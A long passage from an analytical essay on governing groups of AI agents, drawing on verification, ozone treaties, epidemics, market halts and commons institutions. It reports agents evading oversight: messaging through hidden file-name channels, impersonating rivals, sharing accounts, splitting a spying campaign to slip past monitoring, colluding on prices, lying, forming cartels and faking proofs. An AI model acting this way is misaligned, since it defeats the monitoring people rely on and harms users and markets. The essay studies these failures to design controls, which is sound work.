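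*Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) writes the first check as ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, which means that any system that contains component M and satisfies assumption A also has property P. Splitting the work this way can save a lot of computing. Two programs with 1,000 possible states each can be in a million combinations of states, but with a simple assumption each check may involve only a few thousand.

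The words "whatever the email agent does" rule out circular reasoning. If each agent had to behave well only as long as the other did, both could misbehave without breaking either requirement. Researchers have developed rules that allow some circular arguments under extra conditions.

*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that, for a class of communicating programs, the basic method never approves an unsafe pair, and that a suitable assumption exists for every safe pair. But the assumption used in the proof is a full description of the second program, so it saves no work. According to *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples* (2012), the main challenge is to find a small assumption automatically. Engineers traditionally had to write the assumptions themselves, which strongly limited the method's practical use, according to the review *Handling state space explosion in verification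 of component-based systems* (2017).

*Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) extends the method to components that behave randomly, and *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) extends it to what coalitions of agents can achieve. Both extensions need a model of each component that is small enough to analyse, and a large language model is far too big. So an engineer could test the reading agent on thousands of examples but could not prove that it would never pass on a record.

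The guarantee also covers only the channels the engineer included. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents communicated through a channel nobody had authorised, so a proof that left out that channel would not have applied to them.

### Chemicals that do the same damage everywhere

Ozone-depleting chemicals are a simpler problem because the total damage is roughly the sum of the damage from each release. CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, lasts for decades and mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne released in Lisbon does about as much damage as a tonne released in Lima. If every country cuts its own output, the total falls by the sum of the cuts.

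The Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted in 1987 and every country has since ratified, limits each country's production and consumption of these chemicals. Countries have now phased out 99.5 percent of them, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly because the old chemicals take so long to break down. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to 1980 levels in about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*.

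The amount of ozone-depleting chemicals in the air, which scientists can measure directly, is a better guide to the treaty's success than the size of the ozone hole in a single year. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in recent decades (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong polar vortex, a ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. The hole would have been up to about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

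Those measurements can also reveal cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries had agreed to end production by 2010. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Inspectors who relied on each country's own reports would have missed the problem. But in November 2026 the treaty's members failed to agree on stronger measures against illegal trade or arrangements for new monitoring stations.

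Exemptions have also weakened the treaty. It does not limit chemicals used as *feedstock* (raw material for other products). Negotiators expected this use to decline and only about 0.5 percent to escape. A study in *Nature Communications*, described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), found that feedstock use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent now escapes. At current rates, these emissions could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

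New sources of damage can also add to the total. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* estimates that, in one scenario of rapid growth in launches, the amount of ozone outside the polar regions would fall by 0.29 percent, about as much as the layer has been regaining each decade.

The Montreal Protocol is still strong evidence against the strong claim, because limits on individual countries have greatly reduced a global harm. It is weaker evidence against the comparative claim, because the limits came with a lasting institution. The treaty restricts trade with countries outside it, and its members have agreed on US$695 million for 2027 to 2029 to help developing countries comply.

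### How many people need a vaccine?

Infections multiply, so their effects do not simply add up, but a rule about individuals can still stop an epidemic. Epidemiologists use R₀ for the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. If a share v of the population is immune and people mix evenly, each case infects R₀(1 − v) others. The outbreak shrinks if this is below 1, so the share of immune people has to exceed

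1 − 1/R₀

If R₀ is 4, the immunity threshold is 75 percent of the population. At 70 percent, each case infects 1.2 others on average and the disease spreads, while at 80 percent each case infects 0.8 others and the outbreak dies out, which also protects most of the people who are not immune. If a vaccine works for only 95 percent of those who receive it, about 79 percent of the population must be vaccinated to reach the threshold.

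The calculation can go badly wrong if unvaccinated people live near each other. Suppose a country has two towns of equal size, with everyone immune in the first and 60 percent immune in the second. The national average is 80 percent, above the threshold. But if the towns never mix, each case in the second town infects 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 others. In the standard epidemic model, about 64 percent of that town's unprotected people eventually catch the disease.

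Contact between the towns helps because some of the people a patient meets are then immune people from the other town. If half of each person's contacts are with people from the other town, each case infects an average of 0.8 people, as predicted from the national average. The outbreak can grow only if people in the second town have more than 62.5 percent of their contacts with each other. Health officials therefore need to know where the unvaccinated people are and whom they meet, as well as how many there are.

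Measles spreads so easily that its herd immunity threshold is usually estimated at 92 to 94 percent. A 2025 outbreak in Texas reached 762 cases and was centred on Gaines County, where about 82 percent of kindergarten children had received the measles vaccine, compared with more than 93 percent across the state.

### One car that calms the traffic

Vaccination campaigns have to reach most of the population, but sometimes changing a single part is enough. When drivers follow each other closely, one who brakes slightly can make the next brake harder, until cars farther back have to stop. These stop-and-go waves can form without an accident or a bottleneck.

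*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments on a circular track with one partly automated car among 21 human drivers. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes a run in which a stop-and-go wave had become stable after about 90 seconds, with all the cars repeatedly speeding up and braking. The researchers then switched on the automated car's speed control, and the wave soon disappeared. The experiments also showed better fuel economy and less hard braking.

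A car can calm traffic by holding a steady speed and letting the gap ahead of it grow and shrink, so that the driver behind has less reason to brake. This works best on a circular track, where everyone is behind the controlled car and nobody can overtake. On a motorway, other drivers can move into the gap or pass in another lane.

In November 2022, researchers drove 100 vehicles on Interstate 24 near Nashville. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) analysed the effect of one vehicle driving differently in one of the four lanes. Cameras and software tracked all the surrounding traffic, and the researchers found smaller swings in speed and smaller differences between vehicles. This is encouraging evidence that the method can work outside a test track, but it concerns only traffic near one vehicle and does not show that a few vehicles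 could control a whole motorway.

A few bots can also help a group of people solve a problem. Shirado and Christakis (2017) asked groups to solve a puzzle in which each of 20 players in a network had to choose a different colour from their neighbours. Players saw only their neighbours' colours, so a group could get stuck when each person's choice made sense locally but the whole pattern did not work. In some groups, three of the players were bots. When the bots sat in central positions and chose a colour at random 10 percent of the time, the median time to a solution fell by 55.6 percent, because the random choices disturbed the patterns that left groups stuck. Bots that never chose at random did not help as much, and neither did bots that chose at random 30 percent of the time.

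An inspector who tested these bots one at a time might well have rejected the most useful ones, because those sometimes made choices that were plainly worse for their neighbours. Testing parts individually can exclude ones the system needs, as well as approve ones that harm it.

### Finding the parts that steer a network

Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011) proposed a general method for finding the fewest parts, called *driver nodes*, that someone would have to control directly to move a whole network into any chosen state. They draw an arrow from each part to every part it influences, then select as many arrows as possible without letting any two start at the same part or end at the same part. Each part that no selected arrow points to is a driver node and needs its own control signal.

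Suppose A influences B, B influences C, and C influences D. All three arrows qualify, so only A needs a signal. But if A influences B, C and D directly, only one arrow qualifies, because all three start at A. Two of the others then need signals as well, because a signal to A moves B, C and D together and cannot set them separately.

Liu and colleagues found that driver nodes tend not to be the best-connected parts. They also found that some networks need many driver nodes, with about 80 percent of the genes needed in the gene networks they studied. Müller and Schuppert replied the same year that biologists can turn one type of cell into another with only a few inputs. This is partly because biologists want to reach particular states that cells can already settle in, whereas the theory requires control over every possible state. Traffic engineers also need less than full control, because they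 only want cars to move smoothly.

Cowan and colleagues (2012) raised the more basic objection that in most real systems, a part's current state also affects its own next state, as when a species regulates its own numbers. If B, C and D each return to normal at a different rate, a well-timed series of pushes to A can set them separately, so one signal is enough. The number of driver nodes can therefore depend more on how the parts behave by themselves than on the network's shape. Sun and Motter (2013) showed that control can also fail in practice even when it is possible in theory, because the necessary calculations become too sensitive to small errors. A regulator therefore needs more than a map of who influences whom to decide which parts to control.

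### What the successful cases have in common

Rules on the parts are most likely to work when the effects of the parts add up, the connections between the parts are weak or well understood, someone can measure the target, and the parts do not adapt to evade the rule. Few of the successful cases meet all four conditions.

| Case | Effects add up | Connections weak or known | Target measurable | Little evasion |
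|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive machines | Yes, as stored energy | Known | Yes | Yes |
| Programs checked separately | No | Known | Yes | Yes |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Nearly | Weak | Yes | Mostly |
| Vaccination | No | Partly known | Yes | Varies, since people can refuse |
| One car on a circular track | No | Known | Yes | Yes |
| Bots in the colour puzzle | No | Known | Yes | Yes |

A regulator's job is much easier when the effects of the parts add up. In most of these cases they do not, but the rules still work because somebody knows enough about how the parts are connected. Every case also has a measurable target, but that is not enough by itself, because the managers on Macquarie Island could count rabbits and still lost control of them. The recovered fish stocks fit the pattern fairly well, since catches from one stock add up and managers could measure what was left.

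Evasion is usually partial. The regret audit can secure competitive prices even though sellers react to each other, but a seller can still pass it by overstating its costs. A little cheating does less harm when the effects are additive. If one country secretly makes 1 percent of the former total of a chemical, it does roughly 1 percent of the former damage. In the DeepMind experiment, by contrast, one agent found a way to cheat, which led to false proofs for all the remaining problems within half an hour.

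AI agents can meet some of these conditions in narrow settings. If a shared computer can handle 1,000 requests a minute and 50 agents use it, limiting each agent to 20 requests a minute will prevent an overload. The connections between agents are much harder to describe when they exchange long messages and can look for new channels. Better models nearly closed the ethics gap between single agents and teams in two of the three settings that Shen and colleagues studied, but the researchers could only find this out by testing the teams.

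## What can be governed in the dealings between AI agents?

Nobody can predict everything that 50 agents will write to each other, but whoever runs them can decide which of them may exchange messages, how fast they may act and what records they must leave. Such rules are called *interaction-level governance*. Although they cover interactions, they have to bind somebody, usually the company that runs the agents or the platform where they meet.

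Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) set out a detailed plan for such rules in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any task that people routinely do, may first appear as a network of narrower agents. One agent might find a company's accounts, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, together producing a report that none could write alone. Testing each agent separately would miss these combined abilities, as with the hospital's two agents. The plan therefore starts with the design of the market where agents deal with each other. It still governs the parts to some extent, because every agent must meet safety standards before it enters. Many of the plan's measures do not fully exist yet.

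### Knowing which agent did what

When an agent does harm, investigators need to know which agent it was and who owns it, but agents can make this difficult. In Anthropic's experiment with three agents converting the same program into different languages, one agent planned to make its version identify itself as a rival's so that the rival's software would leave it alone. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, copies of Claude Mythos 5 used accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub that other agents had created, according to Anderson.

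Tomašev and colleagues want each agent to have a cryptographic identifier. The agent would sign its messages with a secret key, and anyone could check the signature. A central directory would link the identifier to the agent's legal owner, and the same would apply to any agents that agent created. If agents share keys, as they shared GitHub accounts, a signature proves which key signed a message but not which agent used the key.

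The plan also calls for logs that nobody can secretly alter. Each entry would include a fingerprint of the previous one, so if someone changed an old entry, it would no longer match the fingerprint stored in the next. This would expose later tampering, but not entries that were false when written or actions the agent never recorded.

Investigators also have to read the logs together. A hacking group called GTG-1002 got a spying campaign past Anthropic's monitoring by splitting it into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents. Each agent's log would have shown only a small part of the campaign.

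Privacy is the main objection to these measures, because a log of an agent's instructions can reveal its user's health, finances or plans. Identifiers can also threaten privacy. If a platform gives every user 100 free requests, someone who invents 1,000 users gets 100,000. To prevent this, the platform could demand proof that each user is a different person, but it might have to scan their irises or map who knows whom.

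### Separating agent markets from the human economy

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *sandbox economy* for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade. The *permeability* of a sandbox economy is how easily events inside it affect the human economy, and vice versa. Someone could design such an economy deliberately, but Tomašev and colleagues expect one to emerge by accident and to be highly permeable.

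Suppose agents buy computing time from each other with tokens that nobody can exchange for money. A crash in the token's value would disrupt the agents' work but would not directly cost their owners any savings. If the owners could sell tokens for pounds, they would lose money in the crash, and if they had borrowed to buy the tokens, their banks might lose money too. A daily limit on exchanges would be a compromise. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that special currencies for agents could provide this sort of partial insulation.

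A market sealed off from the outside world would be safe but useless, so the hard decisions are about what to let through. A person could approve each action that affects the outside world. But if 1,000 agents each made one request a minute, and each request took 30 seconds to check, 500 people would have to be on duty at all times. They might also start approving requests without reading them.

Sealing agents off is easier when their work needs little from outside. Zhang, Peng and colleagues explain that in the run that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, each of the 1,000 agents could reach the shared files and database only through a single gateway. Separate environments also solved the shortages of memory, disk space and processing power that had forced the team to stop or restart more than half of the runs when it put about 100 agents on one computer. But these agents had one owner and one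 goal, whereas agents in a market have to deal with strangers.

### What trading halts did in 2010 and 2015

Programs that react to each other faster than people can intervene have operated longest in financial markets. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by nearly 1,000 points, then partly recovered to end the day 348 points down (MarketWatch, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash*, 2010).

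A joint report by staff of the US regulators for securities (the SEC) and futures (the CFTC) found that an investor had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, which were bets on the level of US share prices. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. *Crash Cart*, by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), points out that the contracts were worth over $4 billion and that buyers were already scarce that afternoon.

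The program mistakenly treated volume as a sign of demand. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next. But if fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 30,000, it would sell 2,700, even though no new buyers wanted to keep them. The regulators found that in one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

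Then an automatic safeguard stopped trading in these futures for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and soon began to recover. This is encouraging evidence for halts, though nobody knows what would have happened without one. The pause did not cover individual shares, some of which later traded for a penny.

Regulators responded with halts for individual shares and funds. By 2015, trading in a share or fund stopped for five minutes if its price stayed at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. On 24 August 2015, US markets opened in turmoil after a sell-off that began in China, and this rule caused 1,278 halts, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) found that the rule halted trading in 302 of the 1,569 US exchange-traded funds, which hold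 a collection of shares and trade like a share themselves.

Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They can't do this safely if trading in either has stopped. A halt can also delay the correction of a wrong price. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $50 a share, but it opens at $35 because few buyers have arrived. If trading stops for five minutes each time the price rises 10 percent, and resumes at the price where it stopped, the price will go through three halts, totaling 15 minutes, before it gets back to $50.

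The Trade reported that an SEC study found that trading rules and opening procedures worsened the market disruption of August 24, 2015. *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) described the study's conclusions as "purely factual", with little conjecture. The study is therefore better evidence of when trading halts happened than of how much damage they did.

People may also rush to act before a halt. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. Prices reached both limits on two of the rule's first four days, and many observers thought investors had hurried to sell before trading halted. The regulator quickly suspended the rule.

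### A halt for AI agents

A system for halting agents would need to measure something other than share prices. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden jump in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, and agents creating new tools unusually fast. The system might first charge the fastest agents more or slow them down, and would pause all non-essential activity only as a last resort. It would also have to find any work that a paused agent had already passed to other agents, which would otherwise continue it.

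Agents might learn to stay just below a fixed threshold, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend keeping some thresholds secret and changing them. But secrecy makes it harder for honest users to plan for a halt. A halt could strand a user whose agent has paid for a flight but not yet booked the hotel.

Measuring speed alone would miss slow failures. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs that based their prices on each other's. One seller's program charged slightly less than its rival, and the other's charged about 27 percent more than the first, so the price rose by roughly 27 percent each time both programs had updated. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds. Baronchelli recounts that one copy of a biology text reached $23,698,655.93. The programs updated their prices only about once a day, so a speed limit would not have stopped the increase, but requiring a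 person to approve any doubling of the price would have.

### Who can message whom

Krier, a specialist in AI governance, argues in an essay for the Cosmos Institute that organisations should split work between agents and strictly control the channels between them. For example, a randomly chosen reviewer could check each message without being able to talk to the agent that sent it. Engineers can remove a channel quickly, while correcting a model's behaviour may require more training.

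One objection is that a clever enough agent would persuade its reviewers. Krier replies that persuasion needs bandwidth, so a channel that carries only "yes" or "no" leaves little room for it. The hospital in Spera's problem could use such a channel to let its email agent ask whether an appointment is confirmed. The channel would also need a speed limit, because agents could encode other information in the answers. A patient record of 1,000 characters takes about 8,000 yes-or-no answers to transmit. That would take more than five days at one answer a minute, but less than five minutes at 30 a second, the rate at which Anthropic's agents sent requests to an overloaded job queue.

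The number of channels between agents affects how far an error spreads, as the number of contacts does in an epidemic. If an agent with a false belief convinces 10 percent of the agents it messages, the belief spreads when each agent messages 30 others and dies out when each messages five, though real agents are less predictable than this. Anderson cites a 2026 study that found such spread easy to prevent at present, and another on hidden associations that would be much harder to filter out.

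*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) tested how a network's shape affects performance by planting faulty agents in small teams. A team in which one agent directed two others, who could also talk to each other, lost less performance than a chain or a group of equals. But when Anthropic had teams of agents build a computer game, the results were about as bad under a chief executive or with fixed roles as when the teams organised themselves. The instructions changed what the agents were supposed to do, but every agent could still use the same forum, so the experiment is only weak evidence about closing communication channels.

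Closing communication channels between agents doesn't help if they can coordinate without them. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

Agents can also communicate through something built for another purpose. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents left messages for each other in file names in a compromised software store. OpenAI cleared the store without noticing the messages, and the agents later set up their message board again. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests, so the incident is better evidence that agents can get around a barrier than that they can avoid detection.

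Cutting agents off from each other can also make them less useful, depending on the job. Anthropic had 45 agents search software for security flaws while sharing a forum, and compared them with agents that searched the same software separately. The agents with the forum found 266 flaws, while the separate agents found 21 using about a quarter as much computing. About half of the 266 flaws were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look, and elsewhere the two methods used about the same amount of computing per flaw. Isolation therefore does little harm when agents can divide the work in advance, but it would do much more in a job where each agent builds on what the others have done.

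### Why variety matters

Copies of one model tend to fail together, and different models may do so too. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models from different companies give very similar answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, models wrote metaphors about time that appeared to fall into just two groups.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined this result and found that the metaphors did not fall into two groups. They also objected that the original study compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, because two metaphors about time will be more alike than a metaphor about time and a soup recipe. Some extra similarity remained after a fairer comparison, and changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the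 hivemind is real.

The evidence is clearer for copies of one model. In Anthropic's writing workshop, several agents that could choose any subject each titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". More seriously, agents playing a repeated game in which they did better by cooperating all betrayed each other in the same round, which sharply reduced their rewards.

Similar agents are poor checks on each other. Suppose a committee of models decides by majority, and each model gets 10 percent of questions wrong. On some questions the models answer independently, and on the rest they all give the same answer, right or wrong.

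| Share of questions on which all models answer alike | Errors with 3 models | Errors with 101 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | almost 0% |
| Half | 6.4% | 5% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

If the models answer alike on half the questions, adding 98 more of them barely helps, but adding three that make different mistakes might help a great deal. Anderson therefore recommends that the model monitoring a group ideally come from a different family than the agents in it.

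When AI agents bargain for people, variety among the models puts people with weaker agents at a disadvantage. In an Anthropic trial that Baronchelli describes, Claude agents bought and sold items for 69 employees. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $38 when a weaker model acted for the seller and $65 when a stronger one did. People with weaker agents got worse deals but rated them almost exactly as fair as people with stronger agents rated theirs. A rule requiring a mixture of models could therefore make a market more stable but less fair.

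### Testing groups as well as agents

Developers still publish few tests of groups of agents. Anderson found in August that, apart from some basic tests for Claude Opus 5, the only group test in the reports accompanying new models was Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending machine businesses. Claude agents in that test lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic blamed particular kinds of training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left them out for Opus 4.8. Changing the individual agent therefore solved a problem that a group test had revealed.

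A good group test changes one feature of the group at a time and records more than whether the job got done. When Anthropic increased the size of teams building a game from 10 agents to 80, the teams accepted a smaller share of proposed code changes, especially with older models. Opus 4.8 did much better on this measure. But Anthropic also recorded how much the agents worked on the same files, and found that Opus 4.8 had mostly avoided conflict by hardly collaborating. Of the models tested, only Sonnet 5 did well on both measures.

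Testers also need pairs of tests in which a change that improves one score can lower the other. In one Anthropic test, an agent chose routes using reports from four informants, one of whom lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 percent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent. A developer could improve these scores by making agents more suspicious, but the agents might then do worse in Anthropic's other test, where each agent knows facts that the others don't.

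*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) compared groups in which every user had their own agent with a single agent that served everyone. The researchers tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on four everyday tasks, and the groups did worse on all four. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget. In group food orders, the researchers stopped agents from placing an order until they had read their messages. This rescued more failed orders than running the task again. The result is some evidence for the comparative claim, because a small change to the interaction helped more than a second attempt by the same agents, but it doesn't show what better agents would have achieved.

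The Fermat proof provides less evidence about which controls matter. Zhang and colleagues applied all of theirs at once, including a later review of every action, so it is unclear how much each one contributed to the team's success.

### Networks that nobody owns

Anthropic could give all 1,000 agents a gateway because it ran all of them. On an open network, common standards such as Google's Agent2Agent let agents from different companies communicate, and no single company decides who joins. Tomašev and colleagues point out in *Virtual Agent Economies* that the market's permeability also depends on the companies collectively. A company that insulates its own agents loses business, while the market stays almost as permeable as before.

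If safety checks add 5p to a £1 job, customers who can't tell which agents are safer will tend to choose the cheaper ones. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes certificates so that safer agents can charge more, but this works only if customers trust whoever issues the certificates.

A central body could run the directory, issue the certificates and order the halts, but a company, a government or a group of agents might try to take control of it. Identifiers that need no central authority would reduce this danger, though a network would still need a way to exclude agents that broke its rules. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Someone harmed by agents on three platforms might then find that no platform had the authority to remedy the harm, even though each had complete records.

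## Can institutions do for AI agents what rules on each agent cannot?

Only an institution can give someone the authority to remedy harm done by AI agents. People used to doubt that the users of a shared resource could build an institution themselves. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share a pasture will keep adding animals until they ruin it, and many readers concluded that only state control or private ownership could prevent this.

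The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), described communities that had managed shared resources without private ownership or central government control, sometimes for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from putting more cows on the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A village official could fine anyone who broke the rule, and kept half of the money. In Alanya, in Turkey, fishers drew lots for their starting places and then all moved along by one place each day, so every crew had a turn at the best spots. A crew that found someone else in its place had a strong reason to object, so monitoring took almost no effort.

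Ostrom also studied communities that failed, and identified eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more also contribute more.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with serious or repeated offences.
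6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government lets users make their own rules.
8. In larger systems, local bodies operate within regional ones.

These conditions don't replace rules on the parts. Törbel's limit applied to each household and was based on that household's own supply of hay. But the village could enforce its limit, while the agents that objected to false proofs in the DeepMind experiment had no means of enforcement.

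### Simulated fishing villages

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim to test whether language models could manage a shared resource. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, learn what the others took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, the lake refills each month. If each tries to take 12, the lake holds 80 tonnes in the second month and 40 in the third, when the agents empty it.

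GPT-4o did best of the 15 models, but its agents preserved the resource for a full year in only 53 percent of runs. Adding a greedy newcomer cut this to 33 percent. Letting the agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21 percent. Asking each agent to consider what would happen if everyone acted as it did also helped, though this changed the agents rather than the institution. All these models are now obsolete, so their failures matter less than what affected the results.

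GovSim's agents could complain about overfishing but had no formal way to punish it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) let agents punish each other in a different game. In each round, seven agents received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into a common pot, which grew by 60 percent before the group's members shared it equally. The agents could also choose to join a group whose members could spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

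If all seven agents joined the group with sanctions, one that kept its 20 tokens would gain about 15. One punishment token from each of the other six would cost it 18, so the group could make selfishness unprofitable. In an earlier experiment with people, the ratio of punishment to reward was 1.66 to 1. Agents running on Llama 3.3 70B nearly always joined the group with sanctions and contributed generously, but their ratio was only 0.06 to 1. Agents running on o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, joined only 28 percent of the time and mostly contributed little. The same institution therefore produced very different results depending on the model.

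Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents write their own laws for the fishery. The agents wrote each law as a short program, which a checker tested before they voted on it. Laws that won a majority took effect automatically in every later round. Laws could cap catches, impose fines, move money between agents or expel a member. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round and starved if its catch and savings fell short.

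The table shows how often a community of five lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, with 40 runs in each condition. Communities that expelled a member could still count as successes.

| Fishery | Sustainable catch per round | Needed by five agents | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Strained | falls to 32.5 | 35 | 5% | 5% |
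| Too small | falls to 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the plentiful fishery could be due to chance, since it was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. In the smallest fishery, four agents could have lived on 28 units. The agents often proposed expelling a member, but they passed only 1.6 percent of these bills when the preview named who would go. In a separate test, Rehm showed agents different versions of one law. They voted for it 8 percent of the time when the preview named the victim at once, and 55 percent when the removal would come later.

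In the smallest fishery, success rose from 2.5 to 27.5 percent when the community was given a treasury of 100 units, which agents could share out by passing a law. It rose by the same amount when the agents were instead allowed to reason for longer. This is unusually direct evidence on the comparative claim, because a change to the community's resources had the same effect as a change to the agents, though Rehm did not compare their costs. The treasury led to more attractive outcomes, however, since ten of the 11 successful communities with one kept all five members, while all 11 that succeeded through longer reasoning had reduced their membership.

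### A public ladder of penalties

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci and colleagues propose an institution whose rules would be enforced by programs, so it would not depend on agents' willingness to vote for painful laws or punish each other. Its designers would publish a list of the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined and suspended, and the events that move an agent from one to another. One program would look for violations in public records, and another would apply the listed penalty and log it. An agent could return to good standing by behaving well for long enough.

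The penalties grow in steps, as in Ostrom's fifth condition, but the agents need not help write the rules or monitor each other. The proposal also uses Crawford and Ostrom's grammar of institutions, which distinguishes norms from rules. "Firms must decide their output independently" is a norm, and adding an "or else", such as a fine, makes it a rule. Pierucci and colleagues regard an instruction in an agent's prompt as only a norm. They want formal penalties because AI agents may lack the moral commitments and concern for reputation that lead many people to follow norms without them.

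A penalty deters an agent that cares only about profit if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain from breaking the rule:

pS ≥ G

Here p is the chance that the institution detects and punishes the violation, S is the size of the penalty, and G is the gain. If colluding brings an extra 100 and the chance of detection is 20 percent, the penalty must be at least 500. If detection rises to 50 percent, 200 is enough. But an agent with only 300 to lose cannot pay a fine of 500, so the institution would have to catch it at least a third of the time.

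Mistakes by the detector also weaken deterrence. If it punishes colluding agents 20 percent of the time and innocent ones 5 percent of the time, colluding raises the risk of a penalty by only 15 percentage points, and the penalty needed rises to 667. Pierucci and colleagues require only that the penalty exceed the largest possible gain, which is enough when detection is certain. At a 20 percent chance of detection, however, a colluding agent facing a penalty of 101 would lose only about 20 on average.

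Pierucci and colleagues also argue that institutions are easier to check than agents. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, any of which might behave badly together, whereas designers can check the list of standings and penalties once and then keep track of 1,000 agents. This probably overstates the advantage, because the detector must still recognise harm that arises from particular combinations of agents, like the two at the hospital. Checking the agents is also easier if all 1,000 are copies of one model, since nobody needs to inspect each of them from scratch.

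### A test with two firms

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the proposal in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. Two agents ran competing firms that could each make two products. The agents chose how much to produce, and prices fell as total output rose. One firm could make the first product for $40 a unit and the second for $50, while the other firm's costs were reversed.

With the demand figures from the earlier study that this experiment copied, two competing firms would each earn about $1,444 a round and charge about $63 for either product. If each firm made only the product that costs it less to make and left the other to its rival, each could earn $1,800 a round and charge $70. They could settle into this division without communicating, much as pricing programs can learn not to undercut each other.

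The researchers compared firms with no governance, firms whose prompts contained a ban on collusion, and firms under the institution. They paired each of three models with a copy of itself and with each of the others, giving six configurations, and did 90 runs per condition.

| | No governance | Written ban | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

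The institution reduced the average severity of collusion in all six configurations. The written ban had no reliable effect. It helped somewhat when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast, but two firms running on GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it.

The institution relied on enforcement as well as threats. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and only nine of the 90 runs passed without any enforcement. Fines ranged from 35 percent of a round's profit to all of it. In the example, dividing the market earns each firm an extra $356 a round. The lowest fine on a profit of $1,800 would be $630, which deters collusion only if the chance of paying it is at least 56 percent. With the highest fine, a chance of about 20 percent is enough.

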